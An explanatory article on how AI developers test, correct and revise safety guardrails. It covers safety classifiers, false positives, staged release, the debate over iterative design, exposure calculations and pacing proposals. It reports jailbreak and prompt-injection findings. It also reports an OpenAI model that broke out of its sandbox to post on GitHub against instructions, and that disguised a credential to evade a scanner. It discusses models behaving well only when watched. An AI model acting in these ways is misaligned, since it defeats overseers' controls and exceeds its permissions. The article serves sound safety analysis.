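# How AI Safety Guardrails Are Tested, Corrected and Revised as Models Grow More Capable

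## What AI guardrails are and how they are revised

An AI guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that stops a model from doing harm or helping someone do it. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use several guardrails on each model they release. Some address misuse, such as a user asking for ransomware, and others address misbehaviour by the model itself. Such misbehaviour matters more now that models act as agents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

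Developers revise these measures often. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had retrained the filter that screens cybersecurity requests by the end of that month, and the one for biology by early August. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, explain that safeguards need revision because developers build them while the models, the understanding of how models work and attackers' methods all keep changing. These rapid changes also leave little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions, and there is still little evidence on how well safeguards perform in real use.

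### False positives and misses

A false positive is a harmless request that a guardrail blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful request that it lets through. In a test described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter's question "What is protein?" triggered a false positive that moved the conversation from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Fable answered the same question normally soon afterwards.

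Misses count as failures because somebody may get hurt. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could give significant uplift to a person developing a biological weapon, meaning it could add significantly to what they could already do with other tools. The harm from false positives is easier to overlook. Much knowledge in biology and computer security is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that stops every question about pathogens and toxins also stops this work. In cybersecurity, a false positive can even leave people less safe, because a programmer who gets no help finding a vulnerability in her own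 code may leave it open to attackers.

Developers can trade one kind of error for the other, mainly through safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag requests or answers in a forbidden category. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company sets its classifiers to block so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the company said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Even at a rate this low, most of a filter's alarms can be false because harmful requests are rare.

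Moving the edge of the band only trades one kind of error for another. A system that tells harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately can reduce both kinds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model handles dangerous requests more safely and also needlessly refuses fewer requests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, than with Fable 5.1, and described the safeguards as equally robust. Attack tests are needed to check that robustness, because a filter that had merely become laxer would also block less.

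### One request through the layers

No single guardrail catches everything, so developers use several and count on one to stop what another lets through. They call this defence in depth. Suppose a programmer who runs a small online shop pastes her login page's code into Fable and asks it to find and fix the security holes.

Restricted access is one layer of guardrails, and it applies before a user types anything. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised security model offered to trusted defenders through a similar programme, Daybreak.

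Classifiers then check her request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so text she did not write can trigger a block. The cybersecurity check has two stages, as SC Media reported from the Fable 5 system card (a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with it). The first stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A second classifier makes the final decision on anything the first stage flags.

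Anthropic trains these classifiers to separate four categories of security work. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), because whether that work is legitimate or criminal depends only on who is asking and what authority they have. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. Repairing simple or known flaws is benign. The shop owner wants both flaw-finding and repair, so her request could be allowed or blocked.

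If the request passes, the model can still refuse it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so Fable should decline to attack a stranger's shop even when no classifier flags the request. In this case it has no reason to refuse, so it lists the security holes and fixes them. Classifiers also check the answer and can cut it off partway.

If a classifier flags the request, the system falls back to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and notifies her. Opus has its own safeguards, but it will probably help with a login page. She can also reword the request, report the block as a mistake or apply to the verification programme.

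Monitoring continues after the model answers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes, and has used stronger classifiers after the fact to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its guardrails. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, because some misuse is visible only across many interactions. For example, an account that requested login pages for four hundred companies in one night would be suspicious, even though a single such request would not be. The company can then warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an intermediate step, in which the model refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

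The combined protection from all the layers of guardrails is hard to express as one number. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs that override its safeguards. Attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025, though the rate had been falling. They also cite research in which sophisticated attackers defeated several layers by tailoring an attack to each. Extra layers therefore probably protect better against casual misusers than against patient experts.

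### The revision cycle

Developers revise guardrails after learning that something is wrong, sometimes from their own tests. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its staff found that the tool could help spammers, so they built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts. After users complained about a hidden restriction on AI development work in Fable 5, Anthropic made the restriction visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Outside researchers also report flaws, some of them through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for such reports. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

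Someone then has to judge how serious the finding is. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks adds up scores on four points: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort a real attack would need, and how easily others could obtain the technique. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. A zero on the first point ends the scoring. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. Breadth matters because the most worrying finding is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful tasks.

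To assess the Amazon report, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, so Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor. The US government had taken the same report seriously enough to impose export controls on the jailbroken model, so a severity rating depends on who does the rating as well as on the test results.

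The next task is to find the cause, which determines the repair. A wrong block may come from written rules that cover too much, or from a classifier that has learned sound rules badly. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that stopped almost every biology question, so that it could release the model for other work without waiting. Staff therefore started the repair by rewriting the rules to exempt harmless uses. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

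Developers can fix some problems without retraining the model. They can add instructions to the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, or change the product around the model. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to test when Claude might give outdated information, and added a banner that pointed voters to authoritative sources.

Before release, the developer runs regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that worked before. Many of these tests start as red teaming, the practice of testing a system by trying to make it fail, with the developer's consent. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how experts probe a model by hand until they know which inputs draw out the harmful behaviour, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations for automated testing.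 OpenAI tested Astra against the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds. Newer models are sometimes worse at resisting jailbreaks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it had observed such regressions in two later models and had adjusted their refusal boundaries in response.

Developers have to watch for new errors after releasing a guardrail. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and these false positives became the next problem to fix.

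### Why a fixed guardrail goes out of date

A guardrail that stays the same becomes less suitable as new models become more capable. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but by the launch of Fable 5 it was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was that in a test, its newest models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, though better classifiers led to fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch. Developers try to plan for such jumps by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed.

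Attackers also devise new attacks as developers train models to resist known ones. One crowdsourced study that Bengio and colleagues cite gathered more than 60,000 successful prompt injections. Skilled attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, which makes any filter that relies on detecting suspicious wording less effective.

Legitimate uses change as models improve. Help Net Security reported that Mozilla engineers worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to harden Firefox with successive Claude models, and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results on measures of flaw discovery. Blocking models from finding flaws now hinders defenders a good deal, though it mattered little when models were bad at it. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt agents during long, legitimate tasks, including some with no evident link to cybersecurity.

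Other tools also catch up, until a blocked task is no longer especially dangerous. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that December, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic applies this reasoning to Fable. It aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so what it should block changes as those models improve.

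Stronger models and better attackers are reasons to tighten guardrails, while rival tools and new legitimate work are usually reasons to loosen them. A developer may face all of these pressures in the same month.

### Who takes part and what each can see

Developers see the most because they have access to the model's internals, its training process and records of its live use. Only they can change most of the guardrail layers. They do not see traffic at other companies or what a user does with an answer elsewhere. They also have a commercial interest in releasing models soon and in judging their own safeguards sufficient.

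Independent evaluators, who have no product to sell, test models. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before release. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, contributed an alignment evaluation to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Evaluators who work with several companies can notice when one company's result differs oddly from the others. They can examine only what each developer's grant of time and access allows, and they cannot learn from a test before release how the public will use the model.

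Two government institutes do similar testing: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before and after the June revision. An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Government bodies can also draw on knowledge of hostile actors that companies lack, and Anthropic argued in 2024 that government agencies would have much of the expertise for testing national-security risks.

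Users are best placed to spot false positives. A patient whose question about her own lab results is blocked knows it was harmless, while the developer has to infer that from the text. Users rarely report misses, because someone who received dangerous help has no reason to report it.

Regulators can set the same requirements for every company and, where the law allows, enforce them. Early government frameworks, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, focus on transparency, model evaluations and incident reports. Much of what regulators learn therefore comes from documents that developers write. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that published evaluations leave out details readers need to interpret them.

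## Theoretical arguments about correcting safeguards after release

Revising a guardrail works only if the developer discovers that it has failed while there is still time to fix it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the car, whose most serious problem, according to a British royal commission in the 1900s, was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

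Collingridge's response to this dilemma, which now bears his name, was to expect mistakes and prefer decisions whose errors are quick to detect and easy to reverse. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. A safety classifier fits his advice well because the developer runs it on its own servers and can replace it for every user at once. Refusal training is much harder to correct in a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public, because anyone with a copy can keep the old version or train the refusals out of it.

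### The case for releasing in stages

OpenAI's answer to the dilemma is to release models early and often, while their faults are still small. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, links this policy to a view of how AI progresses. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little from weak systems about the one that matters, and the safest practice would be to treat the weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which is the best available source of lessons about the next. On this view, withholding a model reduces safety, because the company learns less about misuse and the public has less time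 to adapt.

OpenAI qualified this argument by saying that lessons from earlier models are useful but may not carry over to models trained differently. The company also said that some future model might be too risky to release, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users or release only the tools the model had made.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post rewrote the company's history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions during 2019, combining caution with learning from use. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is a way of gathering evidence, but it does not settle how much evidence of danger should stop a release.

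OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When staff used it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not captured. In one evaluation, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, although the task's public instructions said to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub.

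OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole run of actions instead of one action at a time. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then resumed limited access.

This is good evidence for starting with a limited release. Earlier models had given up when they hit the sandbox's limits, so tests designed around them would probably not have shown what a more persistent model would do. The users were OpenAI's own staff, and the company could stop the model when they noticed a problem. However, this is a developer's account of its own success, and it cannot show how many failures the staff missed.

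A footnote to the same post shows a limit of pausing. The model's published results included a better method for training a small language model. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it, and a series of record-setting entries later cited it. The method was harmless, but if the model had published something dangerous, closing the posting would have been too late.

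### When learning from failure does not work

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is the best-known argument against relying on correction. Engineers ordinarily try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks that if this method works for AI, people will probably survive the technology, so research should concentrate on situations where it fails.

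Two reasons why safeguards might not be correctable after release were already familiar when Wentworth wrote. If a system's abilities jump suddenly, its designers may have to get it right on the first attempt. A system might also behave well in order to deceive the people checking it. Wentworth considers the arguments from some more ordinary failures to be more robust. His main example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but customers have the same problems as before and nobody is working on them.

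He argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This removes only the faults that raters notice. Faults can remain even in a weak model that has no intention of deceiving anyone, because people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake.

In another incident, a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. The scanner failed, but staff could see the problem because the model stated in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. Wentworth worries that if a developer penalises such statements, the model may stop making them and go on evading scanners.

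Other problems stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for them, and repeated testing helps little when the failure does not occur during the tests. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, but someone realises only after the plans have spread that the design converts easily into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large population to reveal what lead does to people.

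Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies to a strong version of this argument, which holds that careful correction could never produce a safe and powerful AI. Harms imagines an AI of roughly human ability that mostly accepts correction and reasons in readable language, while a large and suspicious staff sets traps for it and examines its internal workings. He puts the chance of disaster at about 25% from a jump in abilities, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the developers want. Treating these risks as independent, he estimates about an 11% chance of success. Harms calls this thinking out loud, and he agrees that the attempt would be reckless but disputes the claim that it must fail.

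The two sides differ most over what good behaviour proves. Harms compares the AI to an algebra student. A teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence that the student understands. A commenter, apparently Wentworth, replies that training rewards an AI for appearing to search its own mind for faults, which may be easier than actually searching. The commenter adds that people who rely on an indirect measure are often wrong about what it measures.

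How well developers can correct today's guardrails after release depends on the flaw. They can usually close a jailbreak that a researcher reports, but if a criminal finds it and keeps quiet, they may learn of it only from the damage. Staged release is most useful against flaws that show up early and cause reversible harm. It offers much less protection against a model that behaves well only when observed, or against a single release of dangerous knowledge.

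### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Even a guardrail that never fails protects the public for a limited time, because other developers eventually build models with the same abilities and may not add guardrails. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes using that time. She observes that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

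A terrorist who wants help with a known virus needs a fixed level of AI ability and can wait for it to become cheap. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. She concludes that trying to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently would be invasive and ineffective.

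She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a model first has an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies rework their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new ability private for a while and by running uplift trials that give earlier warning of it. By this argument, restrictions on a model like Fable 5 are worthwhile even if they last only a year, provided that someone uses the year to prepare.

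The time available may be short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Since the strongest openly downloadable models are Chinese, the buffer for some abilities may already be less than a year. Toner admits that her strategy could fail if several new threats arrived together, or if someone found a way to make already released models much better at hacking. She also limits it to misuse by people. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but none with controlling machines more capable than themselves.

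In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a model usually lacks the context to judge a request. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. An email provider can detect that the same message went to ten thousand strangers, and a browser can block the fake login page it links to. These defences also work against misuse of models that have no guardrails.

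An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues against drastic government controls on AI, using nuclear weapons as a comparison. Preventing their spread has taken a treaty, international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling who builds and obtains AI gets harder as developers multiply, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. They present adaptation as a complement to it.

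How well resilience can replace a guardrail depends on the harm. Banks can refund stolen money and software companies can issue patches, so society can absorb many cyberattacks and learn from them. A new pandemic could kill very large numbers of people before a vaccine was ready. The case for strict filters is therefore stronger for biology than for fraud, even if neither kind of filter works perfectly.

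### A simple model of exposure

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how quickly developers must correct flaws to keep up. Suppose that people find new ways past a guardrail independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a month. Each bypass stays open for an average of T months, including the time to detect and repair it.

In the long run, an average of λT bypasses are open at any moment. If bypasses appear independently and at random, the chance that none is open is exp(−λT), so the chance that at least one is open is 1 − exp(−λT).

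| New bypasses a month (λ) | Average months open (T) | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 12% |

A developer that cuts its response time from a month to about a week reduces its exposure from 39% to 12%. If bypasses appear twice as often in its next model, exposure rises to 22% at the same response time, and the developer must respond in under four days to get back to 12%.

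The split between detection and repair also matters. Suppose a developer takes three weeks of the original month to notice a bypass and one week to fix it. Instant repairs would still leave exposure at 31%, while halving the detection time without speeding up repairs would reduce it to 27%. In this example, the developer gains more from better monitoring and faster reports than from quicker retraining. Investigations of live failures show that real detection delays vary widely, and laboratory experiments give some idea of how well repairs hold.

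The formula fails when some flaws are never discovered. If one bypass in ten stays hidden, then at λ = 0.5 a hidden one appears every 20 months on average and stays open indefinitely. The chance that at least one exists is 45% after a year and 70% after two, however fast the developer repairs the others. These figures assume that no later revision closes a hidden flaw by accident. They quantify Wentworth's objection that a developer can repair only the flaws it can see.

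The model also fails when harm is irreversible, because closing a bypass does not undo what someone has already done with it. If each open bypass carries a 1% chance a month of leading to a catastrophe and λ = 0.5, the chance of at least one catastrophe over five years is about 7% when repairs take a week and about 26% when they take a month. Faster repairs greatly reduce the risk, but it keeps accumulating as long as new bypasses appear.

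Bypasses are also not fully independent, because finding one often helps people find others, so several may appear together. The calculation also gives a trick that reveals nothing new the same weight as a universal jailbreak, so developers need severity ratings as well as counts.

### Slowing capability growth

If more capable models bring new ways to bypass safeguards and make each bypass more dangerous, a developer can correct safeguards faster or build models more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in a September 2026 essay that progress may accelerate because developers increasingly use AI systems to help build the next ones. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs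 of AI that improves itself.

These statements come from the developers themselves, and they do not measure how fast models are improving or how often new bypasses appear. OpenAI's 2025 argument treated the steady improvement of models as an advantage for safety. If progress does accelerate, that premise will weaken, because there will be less time to learn from each model before the next arrives.

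AI workers had raised this concern in July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The letter, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was about automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto it.

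OpenAI endorsed the aim. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might have to pace development so that society could "harden" around new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Toner wants a longer buffer for a similar reason. Companies ask for outside help because they face the dilemma in the headline. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but one that slows alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals.

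Amodei also called for pacing in his September essay. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay as a result.

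Amodei's second essay, on November 30, was more specific. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its proposals for Congress, which include independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its newly trained frontier models, with an exemption for safety work. It had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which partly answers TechRadar's complaint.

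How useful a wait is depends on how long flaws take to surface. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's flaws come to light at random, after 30 days on average. A given flaw then has a 63% chance of still being unknown after 14 days, 14% after 60 days and 5% after 90. If flaws take a year on average, the chance is still 78% after 90 days. Amodei's proposal would therefore reveal many more of the flaws that surface quickly than Anthropic's current rule does, but few of those that surface slowly. It would not in itself delay a public release, so it would affect misuse by customers mainly by slowing the arrival of stronger models.

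David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A law that applied only to the most capable models would avoid much of that cost. Some of the concern would remain, because the largest companies would still have the most influence over the rules, and a start-up that reached the frontier would have to comply.

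Sacks had made another objection in September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace themselves, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic's six-week postponement shows that he was at least partly right. But Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and a company acting alone might not be willing to wait much longer.

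Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for damage their products cause. Liability gives developers a reason to fix flaws without requiring officials to know in advance which flaws matter. It works less well for harm so large that no company could pay for it. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

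Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban AI surpassing human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain the last belief, and asks whether he would support a pause that included every country.

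Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the only federal bill the company had backed contained none of them. He suggested writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also warned of regulatory capture. Unlike Sacks, who fears that approval will be too expensive for small companies, they fear that large companies will get it too easily and continue dangerous work with official backing. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so a system that approves models one at a time would have no sound basis for its decisions.

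## Laboratory experiments on repairing guardrails

A guardrail repair succeeds if it stops the reported problem and close variants without changing how the model handles everything else. Developers can't easily check this in live use, because they don't know which harmful requests got through. In a laboratory, researchers choose the attacks, so they can hold some back for testing and count every miss. Many of these experiments study safety classifiers, which a developer can retrain without altering the model they protect.

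### Building a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built a filter for questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic started with a "constitution" made up of two lists in plain English. One covers forbidden subjects, such as producing the most tightly controlled chemical agents, and the other covers permitted ones, including school chemistry, cooking and the safe storage of household products.

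A language model with no training in refusing harmful requests then writes example requests and answers for both lists. Another model discards the examples in which the first one refused anyway. Software turns each remaining example into many by translating it, rewording it or wrapping it in a known jailbreak. Poor examples can make the classifier worse. The team considered adding machine-generated attacks, but the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden subjects, so the team trained the chemical-weapons filter without these attacks.

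Next, the researchers train two classifiers on the labelled examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads the model's answer as it appears and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Write p_t for the estimate after t tokens, and y for the true label, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Training mainly reduces this sum over all positions t:

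−Σ [y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)]

The sum grows quickly when the classifier is confident and wrong. Training therefore pushes the classifier to raise its estimate early in a harmful answer and keep it low throughout a harmless one.

The developer then sets a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the combination that stopped the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, such as a rise of at most half a percentage point in refusals in ordinary multi-turn conversations.

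In the last step, the team tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% with refusal training alone. In about 1% of attempts, the answer classifier triggered only after harmful information had appeared.

Written rules make some repairs straightforward, because staff can extend the permitted list and retrain the classifiers, as Anthropic later did for biology. Training data from the permitted list also improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry can use a stricter threshold and still let it through.

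### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, producing 95 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though both error rates are low, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one.

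Cutting false positives by 85% would leave 1,500 wrong flags, and about one flag in 17 would be correct. The effect on misses depends on how the developer reduces false positives.

The easy fix is to raise the threshold. A higher threshold cannot catch any request that the old one missed, and it lets through any harmful request that scored between the two.

This can be estimated by assuming that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width. A false-positive rate of 0.1% places the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average harmless score. A 95% catch rate places it 1.64 standard deviations below the average harmful score, so the two averages are about 4.74 apart. Cutting false positives by 85% raises the threshold to 3.62 above the harmless average. That is 1.12 below the harmful average, so the classifier catches 87% of harmful requests.

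A better classifier moves the two curves further apart. If the averages were 5.26 standard deviations apart, the threshold at 3.62 would still catch 95%.

| Version of the classifier | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 87 | 13 | 1,500 |
| Better classifier | 95 | 5 | 1,500 |

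Real scores do not follow bell curves, and attackers try to make harmful requests score low, so raising the threshold could let through more or fewer of them than estimated.

A 95% catch rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Those attempts would produce about 13 flags, which account-level monitoring could pick up.

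### Refusals and computing costs

Anthropic's first version of these classifiers was far too strict for customers. Sharma and colleagues designed the prototype to put resisting attacks above almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of traffic on the Claude website. Their improved method refused about 1.74% when applied to the same subjects. The chemical-weapons filter, which covered a narrower range of subjects, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

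An average over all traffic understates how often the classifiers block harmless chemistry questions. Among harmless chemistry conversations from a public collection, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a much harder test of scientific expertise. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was that small classifiers were not capable enough to distinguish harmless advanced chemistry from harmful chemistry.

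Anthropic's next system addressed both the weaknesses and the cost of the previous one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that exploited the separation between the request classifier and the answer classifier. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The exchange classifier worked better but cost 50% more to run.

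They then reduced the compute needed by using a two-stage check like Fable 5's, in which a first stage that uses little compute screens everything. Many false positives are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

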